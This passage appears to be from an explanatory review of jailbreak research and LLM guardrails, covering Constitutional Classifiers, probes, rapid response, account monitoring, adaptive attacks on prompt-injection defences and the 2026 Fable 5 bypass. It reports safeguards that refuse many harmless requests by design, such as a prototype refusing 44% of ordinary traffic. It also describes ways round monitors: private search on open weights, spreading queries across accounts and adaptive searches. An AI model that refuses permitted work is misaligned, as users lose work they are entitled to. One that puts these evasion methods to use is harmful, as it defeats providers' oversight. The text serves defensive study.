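The checker therefore can't verify every truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and he extends the argument to systems with a limited prompt length. However, the unprovable truth in his proof is about how long a program has to be to output a prompt x, not whether x is harmful or gets past the guardrails, and x is drawn from the set he defines as the prompts the policy blocks. The proof doesn't show how this leads to a working jailbreak. The conclusion also can't hold for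 every policy, because a system that refuses all prompts has no jailbreaks.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), gives a more careful result. It requires a perfect guard to block everything forbidden and let through everything permitted. If a model can produce any finite text, such a guard exists only when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but none can always decide whether a program will ever perform a harmful action when run, so every guard for that policy makes infinitely many mistakes. Any limit on output length removes this obstacle in principle, because a finite table, though possibly an enormous one, could then list every text and whether it is permitted.

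Amer and colleagues add that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error and doesn't determine how likely a successful attack is or what resources it requires. All proofs of this kind have that limitation. A password-protected account can be secure even though some string opens it, because nobody can find that string in a reasonable time. Vassilev accepts the point and writes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack.

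The proof by Wolf and colleagues suggests a way to construct an attack prompt. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used text written by that copy as the prompt; a few sentences were enough. This method requires a good imitation of the model's ill-behaved part, which is easy to make from open weights but much harder to make for a closed model. Without that imitation, even a short attack prompt can be very hard to find.

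A low average error doesn't guarantee a low expected loss either. Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses by attackers, multiplied by their success rate and the smallest loss a success causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time, and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however well the guard handles everyone else.

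### Unlimited private search on open weights

Anyone who downloads an open model can search it for as long as they can pay for the hardware. No provider can limit their queries, flag failed attempts or close their account. The developer can't monitor Dₜ, and can't recall the copies if someone finds a serious weakness. Anyone testing the safety of an open model therefore has to assume that attackers have access to gradients, no query limit and years to search.

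An attacker can fine-tune away the refusals in a downloaded model, so searching for adversarial prompts privately is mainly useful against other people's systems. For example, if a company builds an email assistant on an open model, an attacker can practise prompt injections on an exact copy of the weights and only has to guess the system prompt and the tools.

How useful private search is against a closed model depends on how often the attacks transfer to it. If each attack found on an open model works on the closed target with probability r, independently of the others, an attacker needs about 0.69/r attacks for an even chance of at least one success.

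| Transfer rate | Attacks to try on the closed model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 1.7% | 41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 69,000 |

If attacks transfer well between models, an attacker can search on another model and leave almost no trace with the closed model's provider, so limits on queries or accounts give little protection. A test that counts only queries to the closed model would then greatly overstate the effort an attack takes. If attacks transfer very poorly, the attacker has to search on the closed model itself, where the provider can charge for queries and watch for patterns. The provider's own measurements of how much searching an attack takes are then much more informative.

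The middle row uses the rate at which attacks from other models worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the late 2025 competition. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker with a few hundred private successes would almost certainly have one that works. But they aren't independent. None of the attacks from Qwen, an open model, worked on Opus, so finding thousands more of the same kind might not have helped.

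Transfer to a frozen model can also change over time, because attackers can develop attacks on each new open model. A closed model that resists every attack developed on this year's open models may be vulnerable to attacks developed on next year's. The risk is greater if developers train those newer models on the closed model's replies, which increased transfer in Angell and colleagues' experiments.

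## What can a provider change while the weights stay frozen, and does it work?

A provider can make a frozen model harder to attack by adding instructions to the input, screening inputs and outputs, or restricting who may send queries and how many. These defences interfere with different parts of the attacker's search loop.

| What changes | Example | Effect on an attacker's search |
|---|---|---|
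| Input | Extra instructions around the text of a web page | Prompts found on the bare model may need rewriting |
| Screening | A classifier that blocks harmful replies | Most failures look the same, so the attacker learns little from them |
| Screening, updated after attacks | A filter trained on a newly discovered jailbreak | Prompts the attacker has saved stop working |
| Access | Query limits and account bans | The attacker gets fewer attempts, and each costs more |
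| Weights | Training on attacks | The failure surface of the model itself changes |

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers are meant to identify what a text is about, whereas a perplexity filter checks only how odd a prompt's wording is. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content written in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Training then has three steps.

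1. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category, harmless as well as harmful.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase this text and combine it with known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks.
3. The researchers fine-tune two language models on the results. One screens the user's input, and the other screens the reply as the guarded model writes it.

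After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.02, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the reply stops at the fourth token. When a new danger appears, the developer can rewrite the constitution, generate new training text and replace the classifiers without changing the guarded model.

Sharma and colleagues tested two different versions. About 183 active participants attacked the first, a prototype, for an estimated 4,720 hours, with rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the prototype answering all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product.

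The second version, which covered chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks of kinds left out of its training from 86% to under 5%. That test was automated and used a fixed set of attacks, so the people who failed to break the prototype might still have broken this version. In the separate 3,700-hour public test, people found one universal jailbreak.

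### A cheaper successor

Separate input and output classifiers can misjudge a reply whose meaning depends on the question. For example, "Yes, the second one" may be harmless or harmful, depending on what the user asked. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers had exploited this weakness. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

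An exchange classifier costs about 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, the researchers put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. The cheap one reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. A probe reads the activations that the guarded model has already computed and turns them into a score:

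z = W · ψ + b

where ψ is the list of activations at a token, and W and b are numbers that the probe learned. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels cover whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless sentence before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that shared sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t by

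wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where τ controls how concentrated the weights are, and each z is first averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a block. If τ is 1 and three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then call the opening harmless without a penalty.

In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decided the outcome. The table compares the four systems. A "serious break" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

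| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious breaks found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest result. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of their other designs refused less than the final one.

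The gain in robustness is also uncertain because there were so few breaks. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. Still, nobody in an estimated 1,736 hours found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

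The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence either. According to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme did find some for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Boundary point jailbreaking probably succeeded against an earlier version too, since UK AISI tested it on the classifiers as they were four days before the trial of the final system began.

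### Rapid response

A provider can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit how long each one works. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a single observed jailbreak. They used a language model to generate roughly 1,000 imitations of each attack, with other harmful requests in place of the original, and fine-tuned an input classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts.

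Suppose a provider finds a limerick that makes an assistant say the forbidden word "banana". A language model can write a thousand limericks about other forbidden words, and a filter trained on them can learn to recognise the trick. A filter trained only on the original might instead learn to block limericks about bananas.

The experiment covered six attack strategies, including PAIR, and three guarded models. Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned filter reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. Without the imitations, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with 1.3% with the full set. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also did well on the original strategies but much worse on altered ones.

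Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. Peng and colleagues note that this may partly be because the harmless prompts used to train and test the filter came from the same collection. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the updated filter and tried again.

Rapid response can begin only once the provider knows an attack has worked. The experiment assumed that a reliable check could identify harmful replies afterwards. If the provider misses a jailbreak, or if one reply can cause serious harm, the update comes too late. The method suits misuse that takes many exchanges over days or weeks, since blocking the attack partway through can still prevent the harm.

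### Bans, query limits and batch-level monitoring

Classifiers usually evaluate one exchange at a time, but an automated search leaves a pattern across thousands of them. Batch-level monitoring looks for that pattern. A modest signal in each exchange can add up to a strong one. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests and half of a search program's. After 1,000 requests each, the user averages 0.5 flags and the program averages 500.

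A chemistry teacher's questions will trigger far more false alarms than a poet's, so a provider that bans accounts automatically after ten flags would lock out some honest specialists. A person may need to review the cases. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary account would have less than one chance in a billion of reaching ten flags, but the differences between users mean they aren't.

Query limits and bans should work best against searches that need hundreds of thousands of attempts, such as boundary point jailbreaking, although UK AISI does not report testing that search on ordinary accounts.

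These measures do little to stop an attacker from searching privately on a source model, and an attack that needs few queries may succeed before any pattern appears. If attackers spread their queries across many accounts, each account may look ordinary on its own, so the provider has to compare content and other signals across accounts.

Such comparisons require stored conversations, which some customers don't want a provider to keep. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a rule requiring the company to retain customer data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this "carries real costs" with customers. *Made with Fable 5.1* says eligible customers can use that successor model with no retention until a new system is ready to keep the data in storage they control.

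### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many defences look strong because researchers test them with old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used four attack methods: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites prompts, and a competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it, and they checked the successes by hand.

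| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% on all three |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% on PIGuard, about 90% or more on the others |
| Hidden checks | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% on MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

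Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Both remind the model of its task, but an attacker can write an injection that looks like part of that task. The hidden checks rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. The attack search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

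Fixed tests can mislead. Standard injections worked on MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, but the adapted search worked 96% of the time. The paper attributes such failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. In research on images, only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave meaningful protection. GPT-5.6's training on attacks from GPT-Red is closer to that approach, but it also produced new weights.

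The table shows how each defence against prompt injection affected the attacker and the user, for agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of queries is the median for successful searches, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
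| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Adding the PIGuard defence made successful searches about three and a half times as long, at 46 queries, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks. An attacker could still finish 46 queries before most monitoring systems would notice. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since successful searches against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence took a median of 58 queries.

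People as a group still did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. However, this compares many people with a single run of the search, which might have done better with restarts. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

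The paper still calls filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and it didn't test Constitutional Classifiers or account bans. The search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a provider can withhold. The researchers left out "plan-then-execute" systems because their attack would nearly always fail against them. In these systems, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection in that text can't add new ones. This works only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

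### Is it enough to raise the cost?

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it tests whether defences can be broken at all. It compares the defences with cryptography, where breaking a good system would take more computation than anyone has. By that standard, a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

Defenders reply that most attackers have limited time, money and skill. UK AISI itself notes that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people, who would struggle to implement something like boundary point jailbreaking. Sharma and colleagues add that an attacker's chance of success falls as a task gets longer. Their best participant got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If each of ten steps in a dangerous process had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten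 would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this calculation as an illustration, and it would not apply to someone with a universal jailbreak.

Making jailbreaks expensive to find also protects less if one person can find one and share it with everyone. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, or $3,000. If the prompt circulates online and works for a year, that is about $8 per day of use, split among all its users. If the provider blocks it after two days, it is $1,500 per day. Raising the cost of a search is therefore worth much more when the provider also finds and blocks successful attacks quickly.

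### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. The products therefore differed mainly in their safeguards and in who could use them. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners.

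Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches borderline material before anything dangerous. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

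Anthropic disputed that the finding justified this. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Neither of its two accounts attributes the bypass to automated search, and the June statement describes a narrow technique based on an ordinary-language request. The case therefore provides evidence about how a provider can respond to a jailbreak, but little about what search programs can find.

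The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The main technical change was a new safety classifier, trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists no retraining of Fable 5, so its weights probably stayed the same.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This resembles the easier test in *Rapid Response*, which used further attacks of a known kind. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

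Some of Fable 5's other safeguards make it less clear that the weights stay frozen. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which says that measures against using the model to develop competitors could include rewriting the prompt, altering the model's activations, or fine-tuning that trains a small number of parameters. Such fine-tuning would mean that some users get replies from a slightly different model. The announcement said that none of these interventions would be visible to users.

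Anthropic later loosened some of the filters. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. In September, Fable 5.1 came with cybersecurity safeguards that produced 60% fewer false alarms, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic's rules now permitted much of what the June bypass had unlocked, so those outputs no longer counted as failures.
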